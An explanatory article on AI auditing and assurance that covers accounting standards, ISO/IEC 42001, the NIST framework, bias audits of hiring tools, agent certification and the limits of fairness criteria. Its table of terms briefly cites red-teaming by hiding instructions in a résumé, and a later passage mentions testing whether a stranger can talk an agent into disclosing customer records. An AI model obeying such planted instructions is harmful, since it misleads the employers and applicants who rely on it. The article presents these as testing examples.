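# AI auditing and assurance: the methods, the standards, and how to fit them to context and risk

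## What an AI audit is and what it can conclude

AI auditing is the practice of checking an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reporting a conclusion that others can rely on. It is one form of AI assurance, the wider activity of gathering and judging evidence so that outsiders can have justified confidence in a claim about an AI system. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, models that help hospitals diagnose patients, tools that public agencies use to allocate services, and general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Buyers, regulators, insurers and people affected by their decisions can rarely inspect such systems themselves, so they need someone else to do it and report the findings.

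The word "audit" came to AI from older professions. Accountants, aerospace engineers and social scientists who study discrimination all do audits, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants have the most settled description of assurance. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements of any assurance engagement: a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

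Suppose an employer uses software to screen résumés and commissions an audit of it. The subject is the tool as the employer used it for one kind of job over the past year. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, an appropriate subject is identifiable and open to consistent measurement, so "our use of AI" would be too vague. The criterion might be that no group's impact ratio may fall below 0.8. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The evidence is a year of screening records, in which the tool passed 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men. The impact ratio for women is therefore 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. The auditor concludes that the tool does not meet the criterion and writes a report explaining what they examined, how they examined it, and what they found.

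That conclusion is firm but narrow. The employer still does not know whether the tool picks good employees, how it treats disabled applicants, or whether next year's version will behave the same way. The conclusion depended almost entirely on the choice of criterion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance outside ordinary financial statements, illustrates this with customer satisfaction. One assessor might count complaints resolved and another repeat purchases, and they would get different answers about the same company. Under the standard, whether criteria are suitable depends on context, and criteria that are unsuitable for a light check remain unsuitable however thorough the check becomes.

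The three parties are the auditee (here the employer), the auditor, and those who rely on the report, who might be applicants, a regulator or the employer's own board. The auditee, someone who relies on the report, or another party may hire the auditor. The auditor may check a figure the auditee has already produced, which accountants call attestation, or do the measuring in a direct engagement.

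Auditors must also decide how sure they need to be. For reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the information meets the criteria "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, perhaps relying on staff interviews and quarterly totals instead of testing controls and monthly data. The auditor then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. An auditor can truthfully write this after looking in only a few places, though a hurried reader may take it as equivalent to the positive opinion. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors sample, use judgement, and work from evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. They ordinarily cannot express either level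 of assurance as a percentage.

Instead of a pass, an auditor can give a qualified conclusion ("except for" some matter), an adverse one when a problem is both material and pervasive, or a disclaimer when too much evidence was unavailable. By that logic, if a vendor refuses to give an AI auditor essential records, the auditor should qualify the conclusion or withhold it.

### Neighbouring terms

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" as synonyms, and so expect different things from the same exercise. The résumé tool can illustrate each term.

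| Term | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring some property of a system | Researchers measure how often the tool's top-ranked applicants turn out to be good hires |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a system to provoke failures | Testers hide instructions in a résumé to make the tool rank it first |
| Impact assessment | Working out who may gain or suffer from a system | Before buying, the employer asks which applicants the tool could shut out |
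| Audit | Comparing a subject with stated criteria and reporting a conclusion | An assessor compares selection rates with the 0.8 limit and reports the result |
| Certification | Formal confirmation that a subject meets a standard | A certifier confirms that the vendor governs its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, requires |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale or use | The vendor documents and tests the tool as the law demands before selling it |
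| Assurance | The whole activity of producing justified confidence | The employer's board weighs all of this before relying on the tool |

The boundaries are loose in practice. Bogen points out that red-teaming can aim to discover unforeseen harms, which calls for a wide range of testers who are free to choose their approach, or to find out whether a known safeguard holds, which calls for specialists and a fixed protocol. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the umbrella term for evaluation, which measures or characterises something, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes do both.

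The line between audit and assurance is more disputed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as looking at outcomes, mostly coming after deployment, and tending to be punitive, while assurance also examines the process behind the outcomes, runs through the system's whole life, and helps the people building it to improve. The paper takes this distinction from business accounting, but ISAE 3000 defines assurance differently. The standard's full title refers to "assurance engagements other than audits", so a financial audit is itself a kind of assurance. Under the standard, work counts as assurance if it produces a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence, whatever its timing or tone. Advice for the client's own benefit is consulting, which the standard doesn't cover.

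The difference between an audit and assurance is partly one of connotation. Kim and colleagues accept that audits are a major element of assurance, and they deliberately chose "assurance" as the friendlier word. But the difference is also practical, because an assessor who has spent months helping to improve a system has some stake in finding it improved.

### Who does the checking, and what they can see

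In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or partner does the audit, as when an employer tests a vendor's tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider does it, but sources differ on how to judge who is an outsider. Kim and colleagues count anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on a literal reading could include a colleague from another department. Bogen instead looks at who decides which systems the assessor examines, which questions they may ask, and how much they may publish.

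Independence and access tend to pull against each other. Employees can usually see far more than outsiders, and outsiders have less reason to be kind. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what the auditor can reach:

- With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. That is enough to run test sets and to try attacks by hand.
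- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The auditor can trace how it computes an answer, or train it further to look for dormant capabilities.
- What the authors call outside-the-box access covers material around the model: training data, documentation, source code, details of deployment and the developer's own test results.

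These types of access do not simply build on one another, since an auditor can have a model's weights and know nothing about its training data. A compromise called "de facto" white-box access lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model but not copy it.

An auditor's access to a system limits what they can justifiably conclude about it. Casper and colleagues note that a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that an auditor with only black-box access may never find out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because querying the actual system yields concrete evidence about it.

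### Two lineages

One form of AI auditing comes from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the best-known variant, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. Because only the names differ systematically, a gap in replies is evidence that the names caused it.

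In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying this method to internet platforms and described five designs. Researchers could read the code; survey users or collect their search results; "scrape" a platform with automated queries; create "sock puppets", programs that pose as users; or recruit and pay real people to act as testers. They considered the last design the most promising. They were less keen on reading code, because harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm processes particular data, and discrimination is unlikely to be explicit in the code. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of Google targets a single company, which may object. At the time, scraping and sock puppets carried real legal risk under US computer-misuse law.

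*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 such audits of public-facing systems and found that 29 focused mainly on distortion, such as skewed search results, and 21 on discrimination. These studies have an auditor and evidence, but often no agreed criteria and no cooperation from the auditee. They can establish that a harmful pattern exists, but are much less suited to certifying that a company manages its AI systems properly.

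The other line runs through engineering and finance. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them then at Google, drew on aerospace, medical devices and financial auditing to design an internal audit that a company carries out before launch. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages:

1. Scoping. Auditors review the intended use and write a social impact assessment, setting out how the system might change people's lives and how severe the harms could be.
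2. Mapping. They identify who is involved, interview staff, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing foreseeable failures and ranking them.
3. Artifact Collection. They gather the documents that development should have produced, including records of the training data and of the model's performance for different groups.
4. Testing. They probe the system with inputs chosen to make it fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
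5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's declared principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers, and write the final report.

Raji and colleagues walk two invented projects through these stages. The first is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the mapping stage, the auditors notice that it may exclude autistic people and people from cultures where people don't smile for photographs. The remedy is more varied training data and an opt-in. The second project is a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can end in a child's death. In this case, the audit may stall or cancel the project.

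An outsider with only the outputs could not do most of this. But the auditors share an interest with the company they audit, as the paper acknowledges, and their criteria are the company's own principles, which can be vague. The paper leaves open how close to parity is close enough when a classifier works better for one group than another, so a SMACTR audit can be careful at every stage and still lack a line between pass and fail.

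More recent work has not closed the gap. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) took three conditions from aerospace: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where faults arise. They then searched for "system integration audits" of AI, meaning audits of how a system's components work together and with their surroundings, and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. Roughly two-thirds of the 58 were concepts or proposals rather than applications of an existing method. Over half did not explicitly name an auditor role, nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

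These figures cover one branch of the research literature and come from a November 2024 search, mostly of academic databases, so they provide little evidence about the audits that firms carry out under private contract. Still, most proposals in the field do not specify who the auditor is, so its conclusions cannot yet be relied on as much as an accountant's.

### Where the positions part

Kim and colleagues hope that AI will follow the older professions in having trained, independent professionals who work to established standards. Supporters of certification want results that a buyer can compare across vendors. Critics reply that criteria suited to one use mislead in another. Raji and colleagues observe that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with drastically different risks.

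People who accept that objection still disagree about what to do. Some would test each system where its users work, with their data and procedures. Others would scrutinise a system more closely when the stakes are higher, much as accountants seek more assurance when a wrong conclusion would do more damage. Still others favour the assurance case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptable for one use in one setting.

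Brundage and colleagues would change the unit of audit to the whole company for frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They want auditors to examine each company's operations, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. They grade the confidence an audit provides on four AI Assurance Levels. They also want checks on particular downstream uses, but argue that these are fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

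Sceptics doubt that audits change what companies do. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as the power to demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. An audit can supply the information, but if nobody can act on it, a favourable report may help the company's reputation more than it helps the people the system affects.

Several of these disputes depend on facts. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, so its record is evidence on whether one fixed test can work. Another dispute is about money, because auditors have a reason to please an auditee that chooses and pays them. The last is about how much an auditor must see and how long a finding stays true. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

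## The case for common standards and certification

Suppose two hundred employers want to buy the same résumé-screening tool. Without a shared standard, each must decide what to test, find someone competent to test it, and persuade the vendor to open its records. Most will not bother. Those that do will each use a different test, so nobody can tell whether this vendor's tool is better than a rival's. Nor can anyone judge whether the testers did a good job, since there is no agreement on what testing should involve.

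Supporters of common standards want to do this work once and share the result. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on practice to argue for such standards. All of them worked for BABL AI, a company that sells audits of hiring tools, and they acknowledge that they would profit if audits became common. They point out that most laws and bills proposing AI audits offer little guidance on how to do one. Auditors improvise, quality varies, and an auditor who gives false assurance may be liable for it.

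Lam and colleagues model their approach on financial auditing. If the criteria are public, readers of an audit report can see what the auditor measured the system against and compare one audit with another. If the procedure is standard, a course can teach it, a professional body can accredit the people who pass, and a reviewer can tell when an auditor skipped a step. Lam and colleagues also argue that a bespoke investigation of each algorithm would be slow and expensive for organisations that rely on dozens or hundreds of them.

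The existing schemes apply this idea to quite different things: a company's management, a legal duty, a product, or the test software itself.

### Certifying the organisation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, the main management standard for AI, in December 2023. It shares its basic structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, so a company certified to that standard already has many of the processes it needs.

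The résumé tool's vendor would first choose the scope of the certification, which could be the whole company or only the team behind one product. The certificate would state that scope, and buyers should read it first, because a certificate for the vendor's customer-service chatbot is no evidence about its screening tool.

The vendor then does two assessments. In the risk assessment, staff work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, using criteria the vendor sets for itself. In the impact assessment, they consider how the tool and its foreseeable misuse could affect applicants and society. The vendor then chooses controls, the safeguards and procedures for dealing with the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, such as recording where training data came from and giving users a way to report problems. The vendor can leave some out and add its own, but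 must explain its choices in a statement of applicability. Before the external audit, it must also audit itself and report the results to its senior managers.

The certifier visits in two stages. In the first, auditors read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. If the vendor's procedure calls for a bias test before each release, an auditor might pick three releases and ask for their test reports.

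One missing report would probably be a minor nonconformity, a lapse in a system that otherwise works, and the vendor would need to propose an acceptable fix. If nobody had ever carried out an impact assessment, that would be a major nonconformity, and the vendor would have to correct it before receiving a certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors visit at least once a year to recheck part of the system, and a full recertification follows at the end of the term.

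Most of these rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of all kinds of management systems, including certifiers with no experience of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those who work on AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is so new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties the standard has to address. Accreditation bodies can also use the standard to assess certifiers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). The publication date matters for older certificates, because companies could seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 for about a year and a half before the matching international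 standard for certifiers existed.

Even a well-trained certifier, though, assesses how a vendor manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. Two vendors could hold identical certificates even if one vendor's tool passes women at 95% of the rate for men and the other's at 75%, provided both vendors assessed the risk, recorded a decision and followed their own procedures. An employer therefore cannot treat the certificate as proof that a tool is fair. The certificate also does not establish whether a product satisfies the EU AI Act's conformity assessment.

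Supporters can reply that a product test describes only one version of a tool, which the vendor may replace next month. A management audit gives the buyer some evidence about the vendor's habits, which helps in judging whether anyone will notice if the next version is worse. I think an employer with a lot at stake would want both.

### A framework without a certificate

Many American organisations start instead from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. Of its four functions, "govern" covers assigning responsibility and setting policy, and "map" covers working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. Governing applies across the organisation, while staff can apply the other three to a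 particular system at a particular stage of its life.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, but it is voluntary and NIST issues no certificate for following it. It describes itself as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", and organisations can adopt it to whatever degree suits them. That makes it easy to start using, but a vendor's claim to "follow NIST" could describe a serious programme or a few hours of reading, and a buyer has no certifier to ask.

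In August 2026, NIST was still revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and it is unclear how much of that material will survive. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile, or tailored guide, for operators of critical infrastructure. It had already published a profile for generative AI in 2024.

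The episode shows a drawback of shared criteria, since whoever controls the common document can change what thousands of organisations look for. Companies as well as governments have an interest in doing so, and Lam and colleagues worry that companies could capture the bodies that write audit standards.

### Turning a law into testable criteria

Legislatures that require audits usually haven't written a test that auditors can apply. Lam and colleagues fill this gap with the "criterion audit", which they define as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard (a "normative framework"). An auditor must be able to verify each criterion with evidence they can realistically obtain, and a system must satisfy all the criteria to comply.

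The procedure has five steps. The auditor first learns how the system works and which parts of it the law covers, through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by reading the original message logs or watching the auditee's staff rerun a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report showing whether the auditee met each criterion, along with an overall outcome and a formal opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

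Lam and colleagues worked this out for New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144. Their criteria fall into three groups:

- Disparate impact analysis, where the auditee must define the tool, describe the dataset and the demographic groups in it, say what counts as a positive outcome, report impact ratios, and test whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant.
- Governance, where a named party must be accountable for bias risks, have defined duties, and have actually carried them out before the audit. One sub-criterion asks for evidence that this party can influence changes to the product.
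- Risk assessment, where the auditee must have identified the risks related to bias and evaluated them properly.

The law explicitly requires only the first group. Lam and colleagues added the others because a calculation can be correct and still measure the wrong thing. In their example, a risk assessment reveals that a hiring tool splits its list of candidates into pages, and that recruiters mostly contact people on page one. The auditor checking the impact ratios needs to know this, because a ratio that ignores page position could miss where applicants lose out.

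They based the method on indirect verification, in which the auditor judges tests that the auditee has run. It is related to attestation in accounting, and it is faster when the auditee has a capable internal team. They also think it protects independence, because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. The obvious danger is approval without real scrutiny, and they concede that direct testing may guard against this better.

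Lam and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A company could study the published criteria and tailor its evidence to them. AI auditors get little training, mostly on the job, though the method depends on judgement at nearly every step. The audit also depends on the law behind it, which may be too broad to give the audit any force, or so narrow that auditors only check formal compliance. They think Local Law 144 is too narrow, since it specifies which ratios to disclose but does not require anyone to reduce the bias those ratios reveal.

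### Certifying an AI agent

AIUC-1 is a commercial attempt to certify the product as well as the company. It applies to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a customer and issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for such agents, runs the scheme. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, it has 51 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Auditors review a company's operational controls every year, and technical testing takes place at least every quarter.

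AIUC-1 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in its testing. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes combining "adversarial testing with structured audit", so someone attacks the agent as well as reviewing its documentation. The quarterly schedule makes sense because an agent's maker may change the underlying model between annual audits. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, presents the two standards as complementary, with ISO/IEC 42001 covering high-level governance and AIUC-1 covering the agents themselves, and says companies can reuse some controls for both.

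In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). SOC 2 is an examination in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems, and software buyers in the United States routinely ask for one.

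Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion about the controls in scope over a stated period, not a guarantee that security problems are absent. The common phrase "SOC 2 certified" is therefore a mistake. For a customer-service agent, a SOC 2 examination could show that the vendor restricted which employees had access to customer records from January to June. It would not normally show whether a stranger can persuade the agent to disclose those records, which an AIUC-1 test is meant to find out. The SOC 2 criteria are also under review, and *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a consultation on new criteria in the same month.

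An AIUC-1 certificate should give a buyer only limited reassurance. The accounting firm KPMG obtained one for an agentic system, and a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that testing had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That is more informative about the product than KPMG's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from November 2025. But the company chooses which agent to submit, and AIUC both owns the standard and accredits the auditors. Much of the public praise also comes from interested parties. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, for instance, calls AIUC-1 the closest thing yet to "a SOC 2 for AI agents", but its author had recently joined the consortium behind the standard. Buyers would learn more from figures on how often certified and uncertified agents fail in use.

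The KPMG executive doesn't think every agent needs a certificate and would base the amount of testing on the agent's purpose, authority and access.

### Shared test software

Standards bodies can also provide shared testing tools and leave others to judge the results. Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022, and a foundation with company members now maintains it. A company runs the software on its model in its own computing environment, so it doesn't have to give the model to anyone. The original toolkit covers 11 principles but runs technical tests for only three of them. It tests fairness by comparing error rates between groups, robustness by altering inputs (for example, blurring an image) and measuring how far accuracy falls, and explainability by estimating how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. For the other principles, such as accountability and human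 oversight, it uses process checks in which the company answers questions and points to documents.

Those first tests suited models that classify or predict from tables and images. For language models, the foundation offers a second tool, Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and helps testers attack an application with hostile prompts. AI Verify does not set ethical standards or a pass mark, and Singapore's authorities say that a tested system may still be risky or biased.

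Inspect is free software for testing AI models, released in 2024 by the UK's AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of problems, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The problems could be chemistry questions with known answers, or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. The solver might give the model one attempt or fifty, with or without tools. These settings can change a score a great deal. Inspect logs each run, so a second laboratory can see what the first one did and repeat it.

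Inspect measures whatever the chosen dataset measures. It makes results easier to reproduce and compare, which is much of what supporters of standards want, but someone still has to decide which test matters for a given use and what score is good enough.

### What surgical checklists achieved

Under most of these schemes, people work through a list and show that they have done so. There is better data from surgery than from AI auditing on whether this improves anything.

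*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila, and Ifakara in Tanzania. It followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Surgical teams went through the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checked that antibiotics had been given, counted sponges, and introduced themselves by name. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

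Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario's government required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

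Part of the difference may be statistical. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was also clear at the lower-income sites (2.1% to 1.0%) but not statistically significant at the higher-income ones (0.9% to 0.6%). The Ontario estimate for deaths, an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), is compatible with a modest benefit but not with anything close to a halving. The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison hospitals and staff knew that researchers were watching.

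The other part of the explanation is how hospitals used the checklist. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced it and trained staff, and researchers separately tracked six safety steps. Even after the checklist was introduced, operating teams completed all six steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but those were their own figures. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without really using the checklist, and that three months was too short to change how an operating team works.

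I find Leape's explanation plausible, though the study could not test it directly. If it is right, it should worry anyone who plans to require AI audits by law. Ontario had a sensible list and near-universal reported compliance, but the outcomes that mattered did not clearly improve. Certifiers of AI management systems face a harder problem, because they have no outcome to count that is as obvious as surgical deaths within thirty days.

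### Common procedure, local content

Supporters of standards can let users adapt them. The World Health Organization printed on its checklist that "additions and modifications to fit local practice are encouraged", and the eight hospitals adapted it. On this view, everyone should follow the same procedure, and each user fills in the content.

The AI schemes can mostly be adapted to context already. A vendor seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification picks its controls according to its own risks. NIST writes profiles for particular sectors and technologies. Anyone can load a hospital's or a bank's own cases into Inspect. Lam and colleagues list adaptability as the first benefit of the criterion audit, because the auditor begins by learning about the specific system and because many criteria require the auditee to make and justify a choice rather than meet a numerical threshold.

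I think this answers the charge of rigidity, but it loses some of the comparability that made standards attractive. For example, one criterion requires the auditee to define a "positive outcome". If that is an interview, the résumé tool that passed 300 women and 400 men from equal numbers of applicants has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, as before. If it is a job, and the employer hires 45 of those women and 50 of those men, the ratio is 0.90. With a minimum of 0.8, the same tool used on the same applicants fails under the first definition and passes under the second, and there are reasonable arguments for each.

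A common procedure cannot remove that choice, but it can force the employer to state it and defend it to a trained auditor. A buyer comparing two tools can then see that one vendor counted interviews and the other counted jobs. This is less useful than a score that means the same thing everywhere, but the two hundred employers would still be better off than if each had started from scratch.

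## The case against universal checklists

A universal checklist gives every AI system the same items to satisfy, and often the same pass marks. Most critics would accept a common audit procedure, but they object to fixing the content before anyone knows what the system is for. Synoptix, a company that sells assurance work, makes this objection in *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, on the website of techUK, a British technology trade body. It doubts that a predefined set of controls can cover the risks of every model, dataset and use, and names the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the approaches that fall short. That is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which lets companies choose their own controls. But other lists are less flexible, and critics make four arguments against them.

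### A fair tool in an unfair process

Programmers usually describe software by what goes in and what comes out, and ignore everything around it. This is called abstraction, and it lets the same code rank job applicants in one place and loan applicants in another. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that this approach fails for fairness, because people experience fairness or unfairness in the decisions of a court or an employer, and the software is only one part of how those institutions decide. The paper names five mistakes, or "traps", that come from overlooking the rest of the institution.

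The framing trap is to leave out part of the process that determines the outcome. The maker of a risk score for courts may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some figure if courts use certain thresholds. But judges decide who goes to jail, and they follow the scores inconsistently, so the guarantee may not hold for their decisions. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose the résumé tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. If recruiters interview every recommended man but skip nine of the recommended women, the ratio at the interview stage is 27 to 40, or about 0.68, even though the tool still passes its audit.

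The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. A hiring tool trained on applicants for graduate jobs might penalise career breaks, which could be common among good applicants for care work. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts doing the same job may differ too much to share a tool. Hospitals have had this problem too, with a sepsis model that performed much worse in use than its developer had reported.

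The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for a whole social concept. The 0.8 threshold for impact ratios comes from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, and checking it is only the first step in American discrimination law. The employer can then argue that the test is job-related and a business necessity, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A checklist that covers only the 0.8 threshold leaves out both of these later steps.

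The ripple effect trap is assuming that people will behave as they did before a tool was introduced. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, relies partly on a questionnaire that asks defendants how many of their friends have been arrested. Defendants have a reason to lie. If the scoring depends on honest answers, testing it on honest answers will be a poor guide to how it works in court.

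Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release most people charged with non-violent offences instead of using a risk score. An audit checklist usually has no line for that option, because it starts from an existing system.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and do not estimate how often a tool that passes in the abstract fails in use. Some properties also matter in every setting. A tool that exposes applicants' personal data to strangers, for example, is unsuitable for any office. The paper's remedy is also a list, since it recommends that designers ask about the five traps in reverse order, starting with whether technology is appropriate at all. The argument therefore counts against lists with fixed answers much more than against lists of questions.

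### Criteria that exclude each other

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both were right about the numbers and that one finding followed from the other.

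Her proof needs four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

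In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. It also wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR people who do not reoffend. Out of all the flags, a share PPV are correct and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, so the number of wrong flags equals the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV) / PPV. Cancelling N gives:

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives Chouldechova's relation:

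FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
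| Wrong flags (30% of all flags) | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 0.30 | 90 / 700 ≈ 0.13 |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet non-reoffenders in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The designer could close that gap by wrongly flagging 210 people in group B instead of 90, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 0.30, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct.

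A tool can have equal PPV, FPR and FNR across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool makes practically no mistakes. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. No realistic tool for that court, including the best one available, could therefore pass a checklist that required all three measures to be exactly equal.

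Someone has to choose which fairness criterion to apply, and the right choice depends on how the decision affects people. Selbst and colleagues point out that a false positive in court can keep a person locked up, while an employer who wrongly advances an applicant loses only a little time. In hiring, the worse mistake is to deny a good applicant an interview. Chouldechova notes that another criterion, equal selection rates, suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

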